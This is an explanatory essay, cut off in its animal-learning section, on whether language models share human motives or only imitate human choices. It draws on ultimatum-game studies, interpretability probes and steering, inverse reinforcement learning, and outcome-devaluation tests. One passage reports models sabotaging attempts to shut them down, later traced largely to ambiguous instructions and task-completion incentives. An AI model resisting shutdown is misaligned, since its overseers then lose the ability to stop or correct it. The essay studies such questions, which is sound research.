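# Telling shared motives from shared choices in comparisons of brains and AI systems

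## Shared choices and shared motives

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems often make the same choice, though not always for the same reason. A motive is an internal state that favours some outcome and changes what a system does when the outcome's value, or the means of reaching it, changes. Hunger, for example, leads a person who finds the kitchen locked to try the shop, and the person stops looking for food after a large meal. A state counts as a motive because of these effects, whether or not it is consciously felt. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make many choices that resemble human ones, and researchers disagree about whether anything like a motive produces them.

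A system that shares a human motive should keep choosing as people do when circumstances change, but one that has learned only the pattern of human choices may stop doing so outside the cases it learned from. Some proposals for safer AI rely on the first possibility. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, considers copying features of the brain and training models on brain data, partly because people cope well in unfamiliar conditions.

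### Refusing an unfair split

Economists have studied refusals of money since 1982 with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum, say $10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both take their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But according to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, an eye-tracking study, responders tend to reject offers below 30% of the total, and proposers commonly offer 40–50%. In *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, participants rejected 42% of extremely unfair offers, 13% of moderately unfair ones and 1% of fair ones.

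Some language models also say that a responder should refuse low offers. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the smallest share a responder should accept, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. On average, Mistral 7B answered 47%, Llama 3.2 3B 36%, and GPT-5 mini 0.2%. The other three models fell between 10% and 17%. Many people would refuse an offer of $2 out of $10, and so would Mistral 7B if it kept to its stated minimum.

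*Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* describes two possible sources of the person's refusal: negative emotion and a deliberate concern for fairness or reputation. The model's refusal has at least three possible explanations.

In choice imitation, the simplest case, the model reproduces the choices people make in given situations without using the outcomes that made people choose them. Text about the ultimatum game is plentiful, and a model could learn that "reject" tends to follow a low offer much as it learns that "pepper" tends to follow "salt and". Araujo and Uhlig considered a narrow form of imitation, which they call Parrot Mode, where models copy published experimental results. They judged from the models' written rationales that it played little or no role. That evidence is weak because, as they also warn, a rationale does not reliably show what process produced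 an offer. Imitation also remains a possible explanation for the results in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), where most models rejected more unfair offers after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper acknowledges that the models may have learned this effect from the many published descriptions of the game.

A simulated motive is a representation of what a person or character wants, which the model uses to predict their behaviour. On this account, the model represents a responder who resents a bad offer, infers that such a person would refuse, and writes the refusal. A novelist can do the same for a jealous husband without being jealous. If this account is right, refusals should vary with the character, and there are hints that they do. Llama 3.2 3B demanded at least half in most settings but would accept almost anything when it played for itself against another AI.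 It may have been simulating a different character in that setting, or simply reacting to different wording. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explores the idea directly by assigning prosocial beliefs to models and studying how their play changes.

The remaining possibility is that the model has a motive of its own. This would be an internal state that disposes it towards, for example, splitting money equally or punishing a greedy proposer, and that changes its behaviour when refusing no longer serves that purpose. A model motivated to punish greedy proposers would take the money if refusing no longer cost the proposer anything, whatever character it was writing as.

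The philosophers Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, draw similar distinctions between a "parrot" view of language models, several views on which models play characters, and views that credit them with real agency. They find it hard to decide between these views because a faithful portrayal of an agent looks very much like an agent, and because theories of roleplay are often vague about what they predict. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add two more possible causes of the same behaviour: plain instruction-following, and rules of thumb such as "finish the task" that training happens to reward. They cite a report that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation until a later investigation traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. A trained rule of thumb isn't copied from anyone, but it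 isn't a motive either if the model keeps following it after the outcome no longer matters, and for testing purposes it behaves like choice imitation.

### How a language model comes to choose as people do

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model receives text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which for a document of tokens x₁, x₂, … is

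loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The loss falls when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. If a document describes a player who refused $2 out of $10, the model lowers its loss by giving the refusal a high probability, regardless of how it computes that probability.

A language model can predict text better by representing the people in it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that keeps track of frustration predicts customers better. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many such characters, which they call personas. Like Sofroniew, they work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

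In the second stage, post-training, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly selects and refines one persona, the helpful assistant, from those the model could already play. Ratings can also push a model away from ordinary human behaviour. As a proposer, Llama 3.2 3B gave away 68% of the money on average, more than people typically do. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for politeness is the cause.

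This history makes matching choices weak evidence of shared motives. An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Both stages of training reward the model for producing what people would write or approve of, so a match with human choices is likely, and about equally so, whether the model imitates people, simulates them or has motives of its own. Even without this history, choices alone are provably compatible with more than one motive. A mismatch is not decisive either. GPT-5 mini readily accepts offers of almost nothing, which counts against a human-like taste for fairness in that model but leaves open whether it has some other motive.

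### Inherited and convergent motives

If a model did have a motive that people also have, that motive could be convergent or inherited. A motive is convergent if two systems reached it by separate routes, and inherited if the second system acquired it from data about the first.

Biology has both patterns. A human arm and a bat's wing contain the same bones because both descend from one ancestral limb, and Marks and colleagues use such limbs to illustrate how post-training probably reworks existing personas instead of building new machinery. The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, by contrast, evolved separately and ended up alike. Similarly, an AI chess program that starts from random settings and plays only against itself can learn to protect its queen without any human example. A language model that protects its queen may have learned the habit from the many chess books it was trained on.

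Convergence would matter more for theory, because it would suggest that the problem itself tends to produce the motive in capable learners. Inheritance shows only that human text can pass the motive on. But an inherited motive may still be real. People get many of their motives from parents and neighbours, and a child who was taught to share can still want to share.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, reserving the word "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. It observes that training and the prompt together determine what a model does, so a full causal account of the model's behaviour never needs to include an objective of its own. By the same reasoning, people would have no motives either, since genes and upbringing play the same part in their behaviour. The argument still supports a narrower claim,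 that a goal which appears with one prompt and disappears with the next is a poor candidate for a standing motive. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a related objection about emotion, that a model may learn from text how fear, anger and shame relate to one another without having an emotional life organised around its own situation. On this view, better evidence would be internal structure that tracks the system's own history and the effects of its actions.

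### Looking inside

Researchers can use a system's internal state while it chooses as evidence, along with the choices themselves. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the running internal state is called the residual stream. It is a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer takes the list as input and adds to it. The model's prediction of the next token depends on the list after the final layer.

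Much of the comparable work on brains concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets. Many neurons there fire at rates that vary with how much the animal values an option, and damage to the region can cause animals to keep choosing a food after it has lost its appeal.

A value signal is activity in a brain or network that varies with how good an option is for the chooser. For example, a neuron carries a value signal if it fires faster when a thirsty monkey is about to get three drops of juice than when it is about to get one.

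To look for value signals in a network, researchers train a probe, a simple model that reads a variable from the network's internal activity. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activity and w and b are numbers fitted to examples. One variable a probe can read is utility, a number assigned to an option so that higher numbers predict more frequent choice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to read the utilities of tasks for the model Gemma-3-27B. On tasks the probe had not seen, its readings had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities.

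A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers can test that by steering or ablation. Steering adds a chosen direction to the network's internal activity while it runs, to see how the output changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added a "blissful" direction at the words naming an activity, Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference score for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Ablation removes or zeroes part of the network's internal activity to see what depends on it. If a model kept refusing low offers after researchers had zeroed its signal for unfairness, it would not have needed that signal to refuse.

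A persona is the character a language model is writing as. This is usually the helpful assistant, but Berger and Dung cite a model that, when asked what made it anxious, described its heart racing and its palms sweating before a speech.

### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence could separate the explanations, and each has a version for the ultimatum game.

An out-of-distribution test uses situations that differ in kind from those in the training data. For example, the players might divide computing time between copies of a model, a bargain for which human records are little help. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, ran a similar test in which models had to weigh points in a game against losses that only an AI could suffer, such as deletion or reduced computing capacity. Models showed coherent preferences in 5 of the 48 combinations of model and type of stake.

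New incentives change an action's consequences. An experimenter could announce that refused money goes to the proposer anyway, or make a preferred outcome depend on the quality of an essay. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the second approach with seven models and had blind judges compare the essays.

Altering a value signal tests whether choices follow it. In the game, that would mean strengthening or weakening whatever activity tracks how unfair an offer is. The last test checks whether a single internal state explains a system's choices, effort and reports all at once. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) takes a similar approach in philosophy, examining both internal representations and dispositions to act.

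| Test | If the model imitates choices | If it simulates a motive | If it has its own motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoffs outside the training data | Choices turn erratic or follow the nearest familiar case | Choices stay orderly and suit the character | Choices stay orderly, with the same priorities under different characters |
| New incentives | Little changes unless human text shows how to respond | The response is the one such a character would make | Actions and effort shift towards the favoured outcome, whatever the character |
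| Altered value signals | Effects stay tied to particular words and situations | Choices shift, and predictions about other people shift about as much | The system's own choices shift more than its predictions about others |
| Agreement of behaviour and mechanism | Choices, reports and internal activity agree only where human text links them | They agree within a character and come apart between characters | One internal state predicts all of them across characters, and altering it moves them together |

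These predictions are tendencies. An imitator that has learned from enough text may extrapolate smoothly to cases nobody has written about, so orderly choices in such cases are only modest evidence against imitation.

It is even harder to distinguish a simulated motive from the system's own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from one in which the network has its own aims and only plays the assistant to one in which the network is neutral and only the characters have aims. If a motive began as part of the assistant persona but came to govern nearly everything the system did, even when it was writing as someone else, it would meet the definition of a motive. "Simulated" would then describe only how it began. Early evidence on whether any motive reaches that far is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours coin flips that lead to tasks it prefers even when it is completing the user's words,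 but the preference signal in Gemma-3-27B changes with the active persona.

The tests come from separate fields. Animal learning researchers developed outcome devaluation, in which they make an outcome less desirable after training and then check whether the action that earns it declines before any new feedback. Economists worked out how to infer utilities from choices and how to vary incentives. Neuroscientists record and disturb value signals in brains, and interpretability researchers do much the same with the inner workings of AI models.

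No study appears to run all four tests on one system, let alone on both a model and a brain. Several combine two or three methods. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) linked models' reports of motivation to their choices, effort and response to incentives, but did not examine mechanism. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined altered environments with probes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inferred preferences from behaviour, read beliefs from internal activity and then intervened on both the model's written reasoning and its internal states. It used a simple grid world with known optimal actions, which is better suited to testing whether a model uses what it represents than what it favours when nobody has set it a goal.

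*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) comes closest. It borrows a method from animal research, conditioned place preference, in which an animal comes to favour a place where something good happened to it. The models wrote about visits to two meaningless "zones". The researchers then steered each model in a positive or negative direction while it processed the passages about one zone, switched the steering off, and asked which zone it would continue in. In five of seven models the choice followed the steering, although the visible text was identical in every condition. The effect was nearly absent before post-training and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on preferred answers, which suggests that a representation learned from human text took on a new role in the model's choices.

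They also rewrote the visits as those of a person called Maya. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they tested. This is closer to the table's entry for a simulated motive, but Berg and Kaiser interpret it a little differently. In their view, the model seems to store the steered state as a fact about the zone that would make it attractive or unattractive to anybody.

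## Why choices alone cannot identify a motive

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and the system learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

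*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), poses the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. It describes the whole set of rewards that make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, which can be infinite. Recommending a good route to a traveller doesn't require finding their true reward, only one that leads to similar routes.

### Many rewards for one pattern of behaviour

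The standard setting has a list of situations, such as the squares of a maze, and actions that lead from one situation to another with known probabilities. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Ng and Russell proved that an observed policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every alternative action a,

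(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

R lists the reward in each situation, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy and under action a. V is the expected total discounted reward from each situation under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to situations at least as good as those that any other action would lead to.

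A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because V is then zero and all actions are equally good. Someone who wants nothing could therefore behave in any way, including exactly like someone who wants juice.

Some of the remaining ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes the best action, much as prices mean the same in dollars and in cents. Other differences in reward matter. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y a little and pass through it when y lies on a shortest path. The agent's route from every square is the same in both cases.

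Potential-based shaping is a general way to construct such rival rewards. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each situation and changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for a café and 0 everywhere else. A walker who enters the café gets a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving on the next step brings a penalty of 5, which discounts to 4.5 at the time of entering. If the walker stays forever, each step inside brings a penalty of 0.5, and these also add up to 4.5 after discounting. The café therefore makes no difference to the best route, however large the bonus for entering. Along any path, the added terms cancel and leave only −Φ for the starting situation, which no action can affect. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal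 policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the environment.

Watching the agent learn may not reveal its motive either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with different expectations about the value of its actions. If those expectations match the shaping potential Φ, the two learners make the same updates throughout learning and, under a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably.

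A reward for imitating choices also belongs to this family. Rawat and Rust consider a reward equal to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that people take action a in situation s. This reward reproduces the observed choices perfectly, and it is a shaped version of the true reward. Φ is set to the value of each situation, so the immediate reward for acting as people did includes everything they expected from the future. A system with this reward could ignore consequences and still match people's choices in the original environment.

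### Juice or water

Real choosers waver, so economists and psychologists often assume that a better option is only more likely to win. For a choice between two options, the logit rule gives the probability of taking the first as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔU)).

Here ΔU is the utility of the first option minus the utility of the second, and β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the chooser is equally likely to pick either option, and at very high β the chooser almost always picks the option with higher utility.

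Suppose a person chooses between juice and water, with βΔU = 1.386. Since exp(−1.386) is 0.25, the person takes juice 1/1.25 = 80% of the time. A copier trained on records of these choices does the same. If the juice is then diluted until its advantage over water is half as large, βΔU falls to 0.693, exp(−0.693) is 0.5, and the person takes juice 1/1.5 = 67% of the time. The copier stays at 80% because it learned only how often the person chose juice. Animal researchers use the same logic in outcome devaluation. Detecting this 13-point difference takes a fair number of trials, because the typical sampling error is about 10 percentage points over 20 trials and 4 to 5 points over 100.

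The original 80% gives only the product of β and ΔU. It fits a careful chooser with a mild preference (β = 2, ΔU = 0.693) as well as a careless one with a strong preference (β = 0.5, ΔU = 2.772). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes the same problem with rewards in general. Rescaling them leaves the predicted choices the same if the assumed noise changes to match. The choices also don't reveal the level of either utility. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices of this kind depend only on differences in utility between options, so a person who enjoys both drinks and a person who dislikes both can produce the same data.

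The problem also affects the dilution experiment. A fall in juice choices from 80% to 67% could mean that juice has lost half its advantage, or that the person is distracted and β has halved. Adding a third drink, tea, helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose β is 1 at the start and the utilities are 0 for water, 0.693 for tea and 1.386 for juice.

| Choice | Before | Juice diluted | Person distracted | Copier after either change |
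|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice over water | 80% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Juice over tea | 67% | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Tea over water | 67% | 67% | 59% | 67% |

Dilution changes only the choices that involve juice, while distraction moves all choice probabilities towards 50%. The comparison therefore shows whether β or ΔU has changed, but it does not determine their separate values.

Group data can hide differences between people. If four people in five always take juice and the fifth always takes water, the group's records also show 80% juice. The logit rule, fitted to these records, would describe a mild preference for juice that nobody in the group has.

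### Wants, beliefs and mistakes

Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. A person may avoid the water because they dislike it or because they think it is contaminated. Researchers can sometimes infer what a person believes if they assume what the person wants, or the reverse. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The study then used the direction of the players' serves to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

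Most methods also assume that people choose well, or at least that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. They then showed that any policy has at least three explanations:

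- a rational planner with reward R, which picks the action that R scores highest
- an anti-rational planner with reward −R, which picks the action that −R scores lowest
- an indifferent planner with zero reward, which produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is

Someone who always takes juice may like juice and choose well, prefer water and reliably choose badly, or want neither and take juice anyway. The logit rule allows the second explanation as well as the first, because its choice probabilities depend only on the product of β, the sensitivity of choice to utility, and ΔU, the utility of juice minus that of water. That product is 1.386 both when β = 1 and ΔU = 1.386 and when β = −1 and ΔU = −1.386.

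Preferring the simplest explanation probably won't identify the motive either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any such program is enough to compute the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. A few extra instructions turn a description of the policy into any of the three explanations above, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account is probably longer, though this is a conjecture, because it would also have to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument depends on choosing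 a reasonable programming language. Simplicity is even less useful for ruling out the reversal, since two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of any program.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They note that people often agree about one another's preferences, which suggests that people share such assumptions. With suitable assumptions, inference can work very well. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports nearly perfect inference of agents' motivations from their behaviour in a navigation task, but correct inference of their belief systems less than half the time.

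The anti-rational planner is a smaller problem for comparisons of people and AI systems than it first appears. If a motive is a state that favours an outcome through its effects on behaviour, then a system that reliably works to get juice has a motive for juice, even if its internal reward is labelled "water". The indifferent planner matters more because it is the same as choice imitation.

### Consistent choices

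Economists often treat consistency as a sign of real preferences. Someone who takes juice over tea and tea over water should also take juice over water. This test rules out random choice. A chooser who flips a coin for each pair will produce a cycle, such as juice over tea, tea over water and water over juice, in about a quarter of all sets of three options. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, so about 30 would have cycles.

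But the test cannot rule out a copier, because a copier of consistent people also makes consistent choices. In the table above, the copier matches the person's original choices in all three pairs, so the utilities 0, 0.693 and 1.386 fit the copier and the person equally well. The fit will stay just as good if the experimenter asks about ten thousand more pairs that the records cover. Similarly, when researchers fit utilities to a language model's choices, a good fit shows that the choices are orderly, but the model may have copied that order from the people who wrote its training text.

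Consistent choices are somewhat better evidence of a motive when the options are new, but even then they do not show that the system would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Changing the environment

The dilution experiment worked because it changed the situation and left open what the chooser would do. Amin and Singh turned this idea into a general method, in which an experimenter chooses a series of environments and observes the same agent in each. In their maze example, moving the walls reveals that the agent likes both x and y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows the experimenter roughly how much more it values x.

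If the experimenter can choose where every action leads, the method can recover the reward to any desired precision, apart from its scale and zero point, which are arbitrary. The experimenter first offers direct choices between situations to find the best and the worst by elimination. For every other situation, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter varies the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best, the situation is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can run these searches for all situations in parallel, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

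Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When the experimenter saw only one maze, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5, even in the best of the many versions they tried.

Shaping explains why changing the environment helps and when it might fail. Rawat and Rust consider rewards that depend on the situation and the action, as log π does. The shaping terms for such a reward are based on each action's usual effects. When those effects change, the terms stop cancelling and rival rewards lead to different behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the effects of actions differ enough between them. If the reward can also depend on where the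 agent ends up, as with the bonus for entering the café, the terms cancel in every environment, so changing the environment cannot reveal them. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that each situation has a fixed reward. They also assume that the agent acts optimally.

Testing an agent in more environments cannot rule out a reward of zero or an indifferent planner, because either can fit any behaviour after the fact. But neither predicts what the agent will do in the next maze, whereas the hypotheses that it wants x or that it copies a particular set of records do. Experiments can therefore count against a specific copying hypothesis, even though they cannot refute every possible one.

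This is also why economists try to recover preferences instead of just summarising behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so a model that only copied past purchases would have little basis for predicting what people would do if the tax fell. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate the effects of lower taxes. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most people better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut emissions.

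### Agents as systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size may block a pipe as well as an engineered plug, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. When the mouse tries to go left or right, it succeeds 75% of the time and slides to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it tries to go right, and 30% if it tries to go left. These numbers swap if the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, or if the ice starts to send the mouse the wrong way 75% of the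 time. A mouse that knows about either change should try to go left, but a copier that had learned "go right" from the original mouse would keep trying to go right and find the cheese only 30% of the time.

The definition also gives a test of whether an agent values something for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. If it still adjusts, it cares about the position itself. The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. An experimenter who leaves out cheese will label position as the goal.

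Kenton and colleagues point out that a system can owe its apparent purpose to the process that made it. A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. On their account, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. The same reasoning applies to a copier trained on people's choices. If the juice had been weaker when the people chose, they would have chosen differently, and the copier trained on those choices would have been different too. The people were sensitive to the outcomes, while the copier only learned the choices that resulted.

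They apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would pursue a different policy only if developers retrained them. Language models are a less clear case. Their weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed afterward, but a model can read a description of new consequences and change its answer at once. An experimenter can therefore test a model without retraining it, provided the prompt makes the change clear. A model that passes has done more than repeat familiar choices, but it may still be representing how a person would respond, in which case the motive would be simulated.

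### The perfect imitator

One objection is that a good enough imitator of people's choices must itself have a motive. People change what they do when someone dilutes the juice, locks the kitchen or doubles the price. To match them in all such cases, an imitator would have to keep track of what juice is worth and how to get it, and whatever did this inside the imitator would seem to be a motive.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) has a related result about knowledge. It shows how to extract facts about cause and effect from the choices of a policy that stays optimal as its environment changes. The procedure mixes two changes to the environment in varying proportions and finds the point at which the best decision switches, which reveals how strongly one thing affects another. A policy that stays optimal under enough changes must therefore contain much information about how the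 world works. But the procedure takes the system's utility as given, so it doesn't show whether a good imitator must also have acquired that utility.

The objection depends on how many situations the match covers. Suppose the copier's records include some choices between diluted juice and water, in which people took the juice 67% of the time. A copier that can detect the dilution will learn to do the same. The records don't include choices between diluted juice and tea, where the person would choose the juice 50% of the time. A copier that has learned that dilution lowers the value of juice, and uses that estimate in every comparison, will also choose the juice 50% of the time. A copier that has stored a separate frequency for each pair may instead choose it 67% of the time, the rate it learned for ordinary juice and tea. Both copiers match the person perfectly on the recorded choices, but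 only the first has anything like a value for juice.

The more choices a system must reproduce, the less plausible it is that it stores each one separately. With 100 drinks, a system can store the relative worth of each with 99 numbers, but it needs 4,950 to store a frequency for every pair. If the choice also depends on 30 yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the person is thirsty or the kitchen is locked, there are more than a billion combinations of circumstances. A network of limited size would do better to represent worth, thirst and access separately and combine them when needed. This makes shared internal variables likely in a very good imitator but does not prove they exist, since a network might use them for common cases and rely on cruder associations elsewhere.

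To rule out choice imitation, the match must extend to cases in which actions have new effects and outcomes have new values, including combinations for which the system has no record to copy. The system must also receive the information that people act on. A copier that sees only the label on the bottle cannot respond to dilution, however good its training. Matches in familiar cases do not establish that the system would match people in new ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even perfect knowledge of a policy in one environment leaves the reward unconstrained wherever the policy never goes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well past behaviour can predict behaviour in new environments, even when a world model is assumed to guide the system.

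An imitator that met all these conditions would have to contain something that works as a motive whenever it imitates a person. Whether the motive was the system's own would depend partly on whom it imitated. If it matched a single person in everything they did, and never did anything else, its motive could never differ from that person's. But a language model learns from the writing of millions of people who want different things. To predict both a person who loves juice and one who can't stand it, the model must represent both preferences and use each in the right place, which it can do without having either preference itself.

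## Tests of goal pursuit in animals and people

A rat may press a lever to get food, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the movement. Animal researchers call an action goal-directed if it depends on what outcome the animal expects and how much it currently wants that outcome, and a habit if the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome. A habit resembles choice imitation, except that the animal repeats its own earlier choices instead of someone else's.

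### Making the food worse

Outcome devaluation separates habits from goal-directed actions by making an animal want a food less. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a typical experiment. A rat first learns a different action for each of two foods, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water. The experimenter then lets the rat eat its fill of one food, say the pellets. Finally, the rat gets the lever and the chain together, but neither delivers anything. Rats tend to neglect the lever, whose food they no longer want. If they were just tired or full, they would neglect the chain as well.

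The last step has to be free of food because a rat could otherwise learn the right answer during the test. Imagine a rat that has no idea what the lever delivers and stores only a number, V, for how well each action has gone. After each result r, the number moves a fifth of the way towards it:

V ← V + 0.2(r − V).

Suppose V starts at 1 for both actions. If the lever kept delivering a food that now counts as −1, its V would fall to 0.6, 0.28 and 0.02 over the first three presses and turn negative after the fourth. The rat would stop pressing the lever without ever having known what pressing it produced. When no food arrives, r is 0 for both actions, so their V values fall equally over the same number of tries. A preference for the chain must then come from what the rat knew before the test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that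 the rat must know which action brings which outcome and judge that outcome by its present needs.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by making the animal ill. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward and then received that reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they returned to the lever, animals with moderate training pressed less, but those that had kept practising long after they mastered the task continued to press, even though they had learned to dislike the food.

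Such a result shows only that the food no longer controls this action. The animal may still have a motive for food, since an animal that presses out of habit still gets hungry. Habits can even be confined to one action. In one experiment, rats trained for a long time on both a lever and a chain kept pressing the lever for a devalued food but pulled the chain less.

The animal also has to find out that the food has become worse. It does this largely by eating the food and noticing how good or bad it now is, a process the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call incentive learning. To test for it, an experimenter can devalue a food for a group of rats, let only half of them taste it again, and then let all of them press the lever while it delivers no food. If rats need to taste the food to update its value, only those that tasted it again should press less. The others may still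 be pressing to get the food, but with an outdated estimate of its value.

### Making the action pointless

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but removes the reason for the action. A rat first learns to press a lever for pellets, and the experimenter then delivers pellets whether or not the rat presses. One way to express the strength of the link is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

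Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter adds free pellets in 10% of the remaining seconds, ΔP falls to 0 and pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. Mannella and colleagues report that rats then press less. The free pellets also make the rat less hungry, which could also reduce pressing, so the result is most convincing if the rat still eats them eagerly.

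Experimenters can encourage habits by weakening this link during training. Under a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a varying delay, and the next press earns it. If the delay averages 30 seconds, an animal earns just under two rewards a minute whether it presses 10 times a minute or 60, so it has little evidence that pressing faster earns more. Smith and Graybiel note that animals on such schedules can form habits even without long training.

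In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on 27 mice whose heads were held still by a metal ring, which lets researchers follow the same neurons under a microscope for days. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla nutritional drink. After training on easier schedules, one group trained for two days on a 30-second variable-interval schedule and the other for seven.

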